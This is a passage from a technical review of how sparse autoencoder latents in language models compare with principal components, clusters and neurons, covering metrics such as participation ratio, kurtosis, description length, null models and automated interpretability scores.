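where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. This weights errors by their effect on the model's output rather than by their size.

The share of loss recovered can be misleadingly high because $H_0$ is the loss after a whole layer's activations are replaced with zeros, which can damage the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Delisle and Tan's SAE for GPT-2 raised the loss from 3.96 to 4.04. If zeros left the model no better than guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens, $H_0$ would be 10.8 and the SAE would recover 98.8% of the loss, even though its reconstruction made the model about 8% more uncertain, as measured by the effective number of tokens it is choosing between.

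### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio describes the cloud without reference to any reconstruction. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ if the variance is equal in all $d$ directions. A low value therefore means the cloud stretches along only a few directions.

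Suppose a cloud has 100 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along one and 1 along each of the other 99. The variances sum to 199 and their squares sum to 10,099, so the participation ratio is $199^2 / 10{,}099$, or about 3.9. Without the first direction, the ratio is $99^2 / 99 = 99$. Calling the cloud "about four-dimensional" would be badly wrong, because it has one long direction and 99 short ones of equal length.

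Effective rank is a second way of counting directions. It converts the variances to shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

In the same example the effective rank is about 19.7, five times the participation ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that the two often move together but can diverge when many small variances add up to a large total, because the effective rank is based on entropy, which is more sensitive to small variances. Language models have many small variances that add up in this way. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that the variances, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off as a power of their position in the order. If the $i$-th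 of 768 variances is proportional to $1/i$, the participation ratio is about 32 and the effective rank about 152.

Both numbers depend on how much data the analyst collects. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the usual estimate from $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons follows

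$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{estimated}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

In a language model, the analyst can record every coordinate, so the term $1/Q$ drops out. If the true value is 100, 100 inputs give an estimate of about 50, and 1,000 inputs give about 91. Comparing a small sample from one model with a large sample from another could therefore produce a difference where none exists. Chun and colleagues correct most of the bias by leaving out the products that pair an input or neuron with itself.

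A low participation ratio isn't necessarily a good sign. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures it on tables of token vectors from several training runs of a transformer. Over the first five layers, the successful runs averaged 98 to 107 independent directions out of 768, while the failed runs averaged 30 to 46. Two failed runs collapsed to about two directions and one direction at a single layer. Yet every failed run scored higher for legibility, because there was less variety left to predict. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that models got better at answering questions during a late phase of training in which the effective rank fell.

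A direction's variance also doesn't measure how much the model relies on it. Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, a model from the research institute AI2. Its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, and keeping only the top 50 gave 30.8%. A score based on variance would give most of its weight to directions that the model hardly needed for this test.

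### Nearest neighbours and clusters

Participation ratio and effective rank treat a curved cloud of points as if it filled every direction it bends into. Intrinsic dimension avoids this because it is estimated locally, from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a participation ratio of 2. Adding the ripples that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months, with a second pair of waves at 27% of the variance of the first, raises the participation ratio to 3.0. The intrinsic dimension stays at 1 because a single number still specifies a position along the curve.

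Chun and colleagues note that the two-neighbour estimator is often highly sensitive to noise. If every point on the circle also has a little random noise in 50 other directions, close neighbours will differ mainly by noise, and the estimate will rise far above 1. They also note that the estimator cannot measure how many directions the whole cloud occupies.

Clustering strength has several definitions. One is the variance that k-means explains. This always rises with the number of centres and reaches 100% when every activation has its own, so the number of centres must be stated. Another is the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is

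$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which is close to 1 for points deep inside a well-separated cluster and close to 0 for points on a border.

Neither definition works well for properties that combine freely, because every combination needs its own cluster. Ten independent on-off properties produce 1,024 combinations, so an analyst could conclude that the cloud has weak clusters when it has ten simple directions.

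Explained variance has the same problem when it is used to measure clustering. At layer 3 of Pythia-70M, Heimersheim's k-means with 4,096 centres explained about 86% of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component alone explained 82% at the same layer of a version of this model. The two studies used different text, so the comparison is rough, but most of the apparent clustering could come from one direction.

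### Distance from a bell curve

The rare, large values that PCA cannot distinguish from ordinary variation do show up in the kurtosis. Let $z = v \cdot (x - \bar{x})$ be the measurement of a centred activation along a direction $v$. Its excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[z^2]\right)^2} - 3.$$

The fourth power makes rare extremes count heavily, and subtracting 3 sets the value for a bell curve to zero. ICA looks for directions on which this or a similar quantity is far from zero. For a property that is either present or absent, and present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the formula reduces to

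$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6.$$

A property present on 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of 95 on its own, however far it shifts the activation. In practice, the activation also varies along the same direction for other reasons. If that background variation is normally distributed with a variance of 1, a property that shifts the activation by 10 units still gives an excess kurtosis of about 24, but a shift of 1 unit gives only 0.01, which would be nearly impossible to detect.

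A search for high kurtosis also misses common properties. At $p = 0.21$ the formula gives almost exactly zero, the same as a bell curve, although the values are distributed very differently, and at $p = 0.5$ it gives −2.

Massive activations also distort kurtosis. A direction with an extreme value on one token in 128 has an excess kurtosis of about 123, so the highest scores may belong to directions that carry little information about the text. ICA programs often reduce this problem by replacing the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly.

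### Description length

A different approach is to count the bits needed to send an activation to somebody else. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for this purpose. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each activation, only the active latents and their values. If each value takes $B$ bits and the dictionary has $M$ latents, the length per activation is at most about

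$$\mathrm{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

The term $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to identify an active latent among the $M$ in the dictionary. A bigger dictionary therefore increases the number of bits needed for each active latent, which discourages the useless SAE that gives every activation its own latent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the formula to one of Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2, with an L0 of 65, a dictionary of 25,000 and 7 bits per value. The SAE's code takes 1,405 bits per activation, compared with 5,376 for sending all 768 numbers at the same precision. For a dictionary with one entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, they give 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 M$. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The SAE's code is still the shortest of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

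The comparison also favors the SAE, as Ayonrinde and colleagues partly acknowledge. The SAE explained only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing apart from rounding. A fairer comparison would be with another lossy code, such as about 175 principal components at 8 bits each, including one for the sign, which would fit in the same 1,405 bits. The decoder's size also matters when there is little data. At 8 bits per number, this decoder takes about 154 million bits, which adds 154 bits per activation over a million tokens but almost nothing over many billions.

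Description length can favour different dictionaries from L0. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each property, or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version always has the lower L0, because tokens with both properties need one latent instead of two. With an ideal code for which latents are active, the lengths are:

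| Tokens with both properties | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.94 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 8% (A and B usually together) | 0.94 bits | 0.69 bits |

Minimising bits therefore keeps the two properties separate when they are independent and merges them when they nearly always coincide. This seems much closer to what an analyst wants than always adding a third latent.

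Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The SAE that gave the shortest description of the images had latents that looked like pen strokes. Denser SAEs learned small fragments, and sparser ones learned near-copies of whole digits. The result is encouraging, but strokes are a natural unit for digits, and nobody knows the corresponding unit for a language model.

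Later work has kept the idea of a code but changed what it counts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) counts active latents, measures the loss of accuracy by squared error, and looks for the fewest active latents at each level of error. The dictionary is not counted, so very large dictionaries again carry no penalty. The paper adds a third quantity, polysemanticity, for how far latents mix the true features. Its definition assumes that the data are generated from known features, but no one has a list of these features for a real language model.

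### Null models

None of these scores has a natural threshold above which a point cloud counts as structured, so researchers also need to compute the scores for null models.

An isotropic Gaussian is a cloud of random points drawn from a bell curve that is equally wide in all directions. It has none of the structure described so far, so almost any real activations will differ from it. A stricter null is a Gaussian with the same average and covariance as the activations. PCA, participation ratio and effective rank give the same results for this Gaussian as for the real activations, because all three depend only on the covariance.

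A third null comes from shuffling each coordinate's values across tokens, independently of the other coordinates. Each coordinate keeps its own distribution, including any spikes and massive values, but the relationships between coordinates disappear, so massive values in different coordinates no longer fall on the same tokens. The result depends on the axes. Shuffling along the principal components instead of the neurons also preserves the covariance, which makes the test stricter.

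For the last null, the analyst feeds real text through an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. This removes what the model learned but preserves the structure of the text and the architecture. Every occurrence of "bank" still starts from the same vector, for example, so activations can cluster by token even without training.

| Null model | Preserves | Removes |
|---|---|---|
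| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of dimensions, total variance | All uneven variance, clusters, curves and spikes |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | Average, principal components, PC1's share | Clusters, curves and spikes |
| Shuffled within each dimension | The distribution of each coordinate | Relationships between coordinates |
| Untrained network | The text, its token frequencies, the architecture | Everything that training added |

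The choice of null can determine whether a k-means score on real activations looks extraordinary or ordinary. Heimersheim tentatively reported that k-means explained 70% to 85% of the variance in random data, about as much as in real activations, but warned that the code was unchecked. An isotropic Gaussian could not have produced that figure, because by a standard result in information theory, 16,384 centres can explain at most 3.7% of its variance in 512 dimensions, the width of Pythia-70M. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations could come much closer, because k-means could place its centres along PC1.

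The null should also have as many points as the real data, since several of the estimates change with sample size. Even then, a better score than the null's shows only that some of the structure missing from the null affects the score. Real activations could score better than the Gaussian with the same covariance just because their PC1 is large on a few tokens instead of varying on all of them. Repeating the comparison without PC1 would help check for this.

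### Why no single measure is enough

Each formula depends on a definition of structure, so two correct calculations can support different conclusions about the same data. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, a participation ratio of 2 and an excess kurtosis of −1.5 along any axis in the circle's plane. An analyst looking for low dimensionality would notice the circle, but one looking for the high kurtosis that rare, large values produce would miss it.

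The measures also do not capture whether people can understand the structure. If an analyst shuffled the record of which text produced which activation without changing the activations, FVU, participation ratio, effective rank, intrinsic dimension, clustering strength, kurtosis and description length would all stay the same, because they depend only on where the points lie. But the texts on which a latent is most active would now be a random assortment, and no reader could say what they had in common. Loss recovered does depend on the text, but it measures whether the model can use the reconstruction, which is possible even when nobody understands the vectors.

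In addition to a short description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a reader can understand each latent without knowing the values of the others. A description can be short but unreadable, like a compressed file before the whole of it is unpacked. Checking whether a latent makes sense to people requires comparing it with the text, which automated interpretability scores attempt to do.

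## Do sparse autoencoders compress activations better than principal components or clusters?

An SAE replaces the hundreds or thousands of numbers in an activation with a few dozen active latents and still explains most of the variance. We would expect this if activations were sums of a few features. But principal components and clusters also describe activations briefly, and neither method assumes superposition. The variance an SAE explains is therefore evidence for sparse features only to the extent that it exceeds what those methods explain.

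### One cluster per activation

k-means describes each activation by the number of a single cluster, which amounts to an L0 of 1. Heimersheim tried it on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using about 4,000 or 16,000 cluster centres to match the dictionary sizes of the SAEBench SAEs for that model. k-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance. Plain SAEs did about as well, while better ones often exceeded 90%.

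Heimersheim first reported that clusters explained up to 90% of the variance and beat most SAEs, but this version mixed two definitions of explained variance. Joshua Engels tried to reproduce the result and got only 60%, or 72% with Heimersheim's formula. This led him to notice that Heimersheim hadn't subtracted the average activation. After correcting both mistakes, Heimersheim concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs.

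Engels also ran the comparison on GPT-2 with 3,072 centres. Clusters explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. In an earlier attempt, he found that an SAE with four active latents roughly matched k-means. Identifying one of 3,072 centres takes about 12 bits, whereas identifying four latents and sending their values at 7 bits each takes about 70. Clusters may therefore be the better code for very short descriptions. But an SAE can keep improving as it uses more latents, while k-means can improve only by adding centres. Engels cautioned readers not to rely too heavily on his numbers.

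These scores also depend heavily on the first principal component, which explains nearly as much variance in Pythia-70M as thousands of clusters do. Delisle and Tan report that it explains 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2, more than either of Engels's methods explained. Engels presumably used another layer, another formula or activations without the extreme tokens, so his scores can't be compared directly with theirs.

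If Heimersheim's unchecked figure of 70% to 85% for random data is right, k-means can score well without real clusters. An SAE might also score well on the same random data, which would make a high score on real activations weak evidence for superposition. Heimersheim did not report an SAE score for the random data.

### Equal numbers of coefficients

Delisle and Tan's comparison with PCA avoids the problem with PC1 by leaving it out of the score, which the dominance factor would otherwise distort. Each method gets 64 coefficients per activation, and adaptive PCA, unlike fixed PCA, chooses its components anew for each token. The table gives the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained:

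| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% |
| Seven other models | 33.6–74.5% | 21.1–63.9% | 11.6–31.6% |

The SAE had the lowest error on all nine models. Its error was 61% lower than adaptive PCA's on GPT-2 and 33% lower on Qwen-2.5-7B, where its advantage was smallest. On GPT-2, adaptive PCA's error was itself about a third lower than fixed PCA's, because adaptive PCA chooses components separately for each token.

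Some details of the experiment favour PCA. Both versions of PCA receive PC1 without it counting towards their components, while the SAE has to reconstruct it with the same 64 latents that it uses for everything else. On tokens with massive activations, the GPT-2 SAE uses about 63 of its 64 latents for directions that overlap with PC1. When Delisle and Tan retrained the Qwen-2.5-7B SAE without PC1, its error was 55% below adaptive PCA's, compared with 33% before.

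Two other details favour the SAE. Delisle and Tan scored the methods on activations that the SAE had seen in training, but this hardly matters, because the GPT-2 SAE also left 14.1% unexplained on new text. They also fitted PCA to one million activations and the SAE to five million. This probably matters little, since a million activations are plenty for estimating a covariance matrix with 768 rows.

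### The SAE's larger choice of directions

Counting coefficients ignores the cost of stating which directions they belong to. Fixed PCA has no such cost, because the directions never change. Adaptive PCA has to name 64 of the 767 components outside PC1, and the GPT-2 SAE has to name 64 of 3,072 latents. The number of bits needed is the logarithm of the number of possible selections:

$$\log_2 \binom{3072}{64} \approx 444, \qquad \log_2 \binom{767}{64} \approx 313.$$

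This is less than the $L_0 \log_2 M$ in Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula, which would give 741 bits for the SAE. The sender needs fewer bits because the order of the latents doesn't matter.

The SAE therefore uses 131 more bits per activation to identify which directions it uses. It saves some bits on the values, because an active latent is always positive and needs only 7 bits for its size, while a component needs an eighth bit for its sign. The totals are 892 bits for the SAE and 825 for adaptive PCA.

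The SAE's longer description accounts for only a small part of its lead over adaptive PCA. With 67 more bits, adaptive PCA could keep about six more components, or 70 in all. Its first 64 capture 63.8% of the variance on GPT-2, an average of about 1% each. Adaptive PCA takes the largest components first, so the next six could add at most 6% in total. That would still leave at least 30% of the variance unexplained, more than twice as much as the SAE leaves.

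The calculation leaves out the space needed to store the directions. The SAE's decoder has four times as many directions as PCA, and the space they take up is negligible only when they are used to describe many activations. The calculation also doesn't show that the SAE's lead comes from structure in the activations, because with enough directions to choose from, some combination will fit almost anything, including noise.

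Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, give a limit on how far this can go. Take data spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, with no structure at all. However cleverly someone designs a dictionary of $M$ directions, using $k$ of them at a time leaves at least about

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k/(n-k)}\binom{M}{k}^{-2/(n-k)}$$

of the variance unexplained when $n$ is large. With GPT-2's numbers ($n = 767$, $M = 3072$, $k = 64$), the limit is 30%. Adaptive PCA on the same structureless data would leave about 61%. A larger dictionary could thus halve the error at best, without any structure to find. The real SAE did somewhat better than that. For Gemma-2-2B, which has more dimensions, the same calculation allows a reduction of at most 23%, and the SAE achieved 51%.

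This suggests that the SAE exploits some structure in the activations, but the comparison is not quite fair. Even without PC1, real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes them easier to compress and lets each extra bit reduce the error more. A better test would be to train an SAE on random data with the same covariance as the real activations and measure how much of its lead over adaptive PCA remains.

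Some evidence from another field suggests that the choice of directions matters more than their number. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied SAEs to vectors that summarise satellite images. Increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 latents changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. On one of the two datasets, freezing the decoder's directions instead of learning them raised the unexplained share of the variance from 8.4% to 47%.

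### Clusters with their own principal components

k-means and PCA have opposite weaknesses. k-means adapts to each region of the space but treats every activation in a region as identical, while PCA describes differences between activations but uses the same axes everywhere. An obvious improvement is to combine them, by first assigning an activation to a cluster and then describing its distance from the centre with a few principal components fitted to that cluster alone.

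Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, worked out how this hybrid relates to an SAE. Consider all the activations for which the same set $S$ of latents is active. Within this region, the SAE's thresholds have no further effect, and its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = W_D P_S (W_E\,x + b_E) + b_D,$$

where $P_S$ sets every latent outside $S$ to zero. The SAE therefore divides the space into regions and applies a different linear rule in each one. k-means also divides the space into regions, but its output is the same point throughout a region. In this sense SAEs generalise k-means. They can also have vastly more regions. A TopK SAE has up to one for every possible selection of latents, which is about $2^{444}$ for the GPT-2 SAE.

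Budd and colleagues then proved that, for any fixed set of regions and any fixed number of coefficients in each, the most accurate linear rule is the region's average plus its leading principal components. An SAE can therefore never reconstruct activations better than local PCA would on the SAE's own regions. They also trained SAEs on 100 two-dimensional points drawn from three clusters. As expected, the SAEs had a lower error than k-means and a higher error than k-means with one local component per cluster.

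Local components can be harder to interpret. The first coordinate might track tense in one cluster and sentiment in the next, so a reader would have to learn its meaning again for every region. An SAE uses the same dictionary everywhere, and a given latent always adds the same direction. Budd and colleagues describe this as giving up some accuracy for interpretability, but they proved only the loss of accuracy. A shared direction allows a latent to have one meaning across the whole space, but doesn't guarantee it.

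The theorem also doesn't determine which method compresses activations better in practice, since nobody could fit separate components to $2^{444}$ regions. Real clusterings have thousands of regions at most, and with so few the SAE may do better.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) tested the hybrid on larger models in *From Directions to Regions*. They used a mixture of factor analysers, which is close to local PCA and gives each cluster a centre and ten local directions. They fitted it to 100 million activations and compared it with public SAEs on Wikipedia text. The table gives the mean squared error for their largest version, which has 32,000 clusters. The errors are not divided by the variance, so they are comparable only within a row.

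| Model and layer | Public SAE | Cluster centres only | Centres and ten local directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lower error in every setting, but in their own results the hybrid had slightly lower error at layer 18 of Gemma, and at layer 8 of Llama even plain k-means with 1,000 centres had less than a third of the SAE's error. A gap that large seems more likely to come from a mismatch between the SAE and the activations it received, perhaps in their scaling or in a few extreme tokens, than from a real advantage for clusters. In the other three rows, which are more believable, adding local directions to the centres always reduced the error, and the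 SAE had the lowest error in two.

The hybrid did this with a much shorter description. Naming one of 32,000 clusters takes 15 bits, and ten signed values at 8 bits each take 80, so the description takes 95 bits in total. In the Gemma SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, each active latent takes up to 23 bits, so 95 bits are enough for about four, and SAEs normally use dozens. But the hybrid stores 352,000 vectors, more than five times as many as the SAE's decoder. Which method compresses better therefore depends on whether we count bits per activation or dictionary size.

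### What better compression is evidence for

PCA uses only the covariance of the activations, so a method that clearly beats it probably uses structure beyond that. An SAE can use a direction on only the few tokens where it matters, and its lead over PCA suggests that activations have structure that suits sparse descriptions.

But the hybrid of clusters and local directions also uses different directions for different activations, without assuming that an activation is a sum of separate features. In the tests by Shafran and colleagues, it came fairly close to the SAEs or beat them. The compression results fit a space made up of regions about as well as they fit superposition.

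Good compression also doesn't show that individual latents match features. Suppose the model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time to describe it. Four latents spaced evenly around the circle leave 18% of the variance unexplained, and twelve leave 2.3%. Twelve latents give a better reconstruction, but they split one feature among them, and none represents the time of year as a whole. If the SAE could use two latents at once, four would reconstruct the circle perfectly.

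*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that when a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents an SAE may use for it at once, the total number of latents needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. It also proves that an L1 penalty can reward extra latents even when a smaller set already reconstructs the feature perfectly. To avoid this, the paper introduces an SAE that switches small groups of directions on and off together. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, a few of this SAE's coordinates predicted the members of concept families more accurately than a few ordinary latents did, but its reconstructions were worse.

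## Are sparse autoencoder latents easier to interpret than neurons and principal components?

A latent can help reconstruct activations accurately without being interpretable. A large dictionary has too many latents for people to check each one against the text, so most comparisons with neurons and principal components use language models instead.

### The automated interpretability score

OpenAI researchers devised the first version of the score in 2023 to describe neurons in GPT-2. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to SAEs. They took 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded a latent's value on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. From the 20 fragments with the highest values they gave five to GPT-4, which wrote a short description of what the latent responds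 to. A second model, GPT-3.5, received the description and predicted the latent's value on every token of ten other fragments. Five of these were highly active and five were random. The score is the correlation between the predicted values $s_t$ and the true values $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}.$$

One latent from early tests on Pythia-70M was active on currency symbols. In the string "for just £5.99 €6.99 $9.99", its value was 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and zero elsewhere. GPT-4 described it as the dollar sign in financial data. If the second model had used this description to predict activity on the dollar sign alone, its predictions would have had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual values over these 14 tokens. With the description "currency symbols", the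 correlation would have been 0.98. The latent's actual score over all ten fragments was 0.38, so a poor description can give an interpretable latent a low score.

Predicting a value for every token is expensive, so many researchers now use a simpler task. In Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, one model writes a description of a latent from 40 passages of 32 tokens each. A second model then uses the description to judge which of 200 other passages activate the latent. Half of them do, drawn equally from ten levels of activation strength. The detection score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the second model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheapest form of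 token-by-token prediction, and SAEBench uses a version of it.

For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the choice of examples changed both the description and its score. Given only the strongest examples, the first model produced a description about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range, it added zones and cushions, but also "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. The second description scored higher even though it makes the latent look less like a single idea. A high score means that a description predicts the latent's activity, which is not quite the same as the latent having one meaning.

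The scores loosely track human judgement. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted about 700 passages. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for the 2023 method and 0.59 for detection.

### The 2023 comparisons

The first results came from the same team's preliminary tests in 2023, on a layer of Pythia-70M with 2,048 neurons. Latents were easier to interpret than neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons. The team tested at most 150 units per method and took the leading components for PCA, which made principal components look more interpretable than they are overall.

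Those 30 components are only 1.5% of the total, but they have the most variance. If the variance of the $i$-th component were proportional to $1/i$, they would account for 49% of the total variance. PCA may therefore already give readable directions for a large part of the variance, and an SAE would add the most among the many components with little variance.

Cunningham and colleagues then scored the interpretability of 150 units per method at each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, this time in the residual stream. In the early layers, latents scored far higher than single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. Their advantage shrank with depth. At layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the last layer they scored barely higher than the other methods.

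ICA did best of the older methods, even though the 2023 team fitted it on only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly. PCA got as many as the SAEs. Liu and Han add that the team used an off-the-shelf version of ICA, which works poorly on language model activations. When they fitted it to a million raw GPT-2 activations and required every component to converge, the fit succeeded at only 2 of the 12 layers. It succeeded at 10 when they rescaled the activations and allowed a few components not to converge. It is unclear how much better a modern ICA would have scored in 2023, but it might well have matched the SAEs before layer 4.

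Latents have an advantage unrelated to their directions because they are zero below a threshold, while a principal component has some value on every token. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by keeping only a fixed number of components active on each token, equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. The difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the gap in scores. When they repeated the scoring on random fragments alone, all scores fell, but the latents still scored higher, especially in the early layers.

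The scores were modest in absolute terms. The first five latents at layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Even at 0.57, the description accounts for only about a third of the variation in the latent's values.

SAE dictionaries with half as many latents as the activations have dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, and they also beat PCA. Because the superposition hypothesis predicts more features than dimensions, this result supports sparse directions more than it supports superposition.

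Manual inspection gave a similar result on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 latents. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded to several unrelated contexts. The researchers also matched each of a random set of latents with its most correlated neuron, and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

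### Stronger neuron baselines

"Neuron" can mean a coordinate of the residual stream or a hidden unit in a feed-forward block. A feed-forward block expands its input into a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately and projects the result back. The nonlinear step gives each hidden number a role of its own. No comparable step applies to the coordinates of the residual stream, and Cunningham and colleagues found in their main study that these were no easier to interpret than random directions, so hidden neurons are the fairer baseline.

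In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. Sets of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the block's output. With a better method of selecting units, about 200 hidden neurons were enough, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs. However, a small set is not necessarily easy to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 relevant neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, such as places in Texas.

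On readability itself, the results conflict. Paulo and colleagues compared latents with the most active neurons on each token and found a wide gap in median detection scores:

| Units | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents of the largest residual-stream SAE | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 32 most active neurons | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 256 most active neurons | 0.57 | 0.53 |

A randomly assigned description scored 0.51, so the Llama neurons did barely better than chance. But in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested hidden neurons from five models on SAEBench and found that they scored in a similar range to SAEs, with at most a small advantage for the latents. In a manual check, they found meaningful units almost as easily among the neurons as among the latents.

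Differences in how strongly the examples activate each unit may explain part of this disagreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. They tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. On the strongest examples, neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents. On examples from the whole range, neurons did clearly worse, because a neuron's weaker activations fall into several groups with different meanings. Paulo and colleagues gave all activation levels equal weight, which puts neurons at a disadvantage.

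Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that some transcoder latents closely match a single neuron in what they respond to and what they write. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these latents made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary, depending on the model's size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activity. In one layer, they were typically active about a third as often as the neurons they matched. The transcoder seems to have kept the neurons' strong activations and dropped many of the confusing weak ones. This is compatible with the lack of resemblance in Claude 3 Sonnet, since a latent drawn at random from a dictionary is usually one that rarely activates, and the latents that match neurons activate unusually often.

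The remaining latents do include readable units that neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase. This almost never happened with neurons.

Neurons are also easier to interpret in groups. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) split the hidden activations of three models into as few as 100 groups of neurons that tend to be active together. A language model described each group, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups responded more to the fitting sentences. The groups generally matched or beat public SAEs, and they beat SAEs with the same number of units trained on the same data. But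 100 groups can cover far fewer topics than the tens of thousands of latents in a public SAE.

Ye and colleagues found that the ten most active neurons per token explained only 16% of the variance of a feed-forward block's output in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 70% for the SAE. Even if each neuron were about as easy to understand as each latent, a reader might need many more neurons to account for one activation.

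### Dense latents

Newer types of SAE have not changed the scores much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared three types on two models with four versions of the score. The largest difference was 0.44 standard deviations, most were much smaller, and no type consistently scored highest. Choices such as which text to use for the examples affected the scores more.

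Differences between latents within one SAE are more striking. Dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, are often hard to interpret from their examples, and some researchers have tried to train SAEs without them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left, and almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE did have dense latents. The density therefore seems to come from the activations and not from a fault in training.

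Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified clear functions for some dense latents. A few track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others help set how uncertain the model is about the next token. Near the end of the model, some raise or lower the probability of all tokens beginning with a particular letter, such as R or M.

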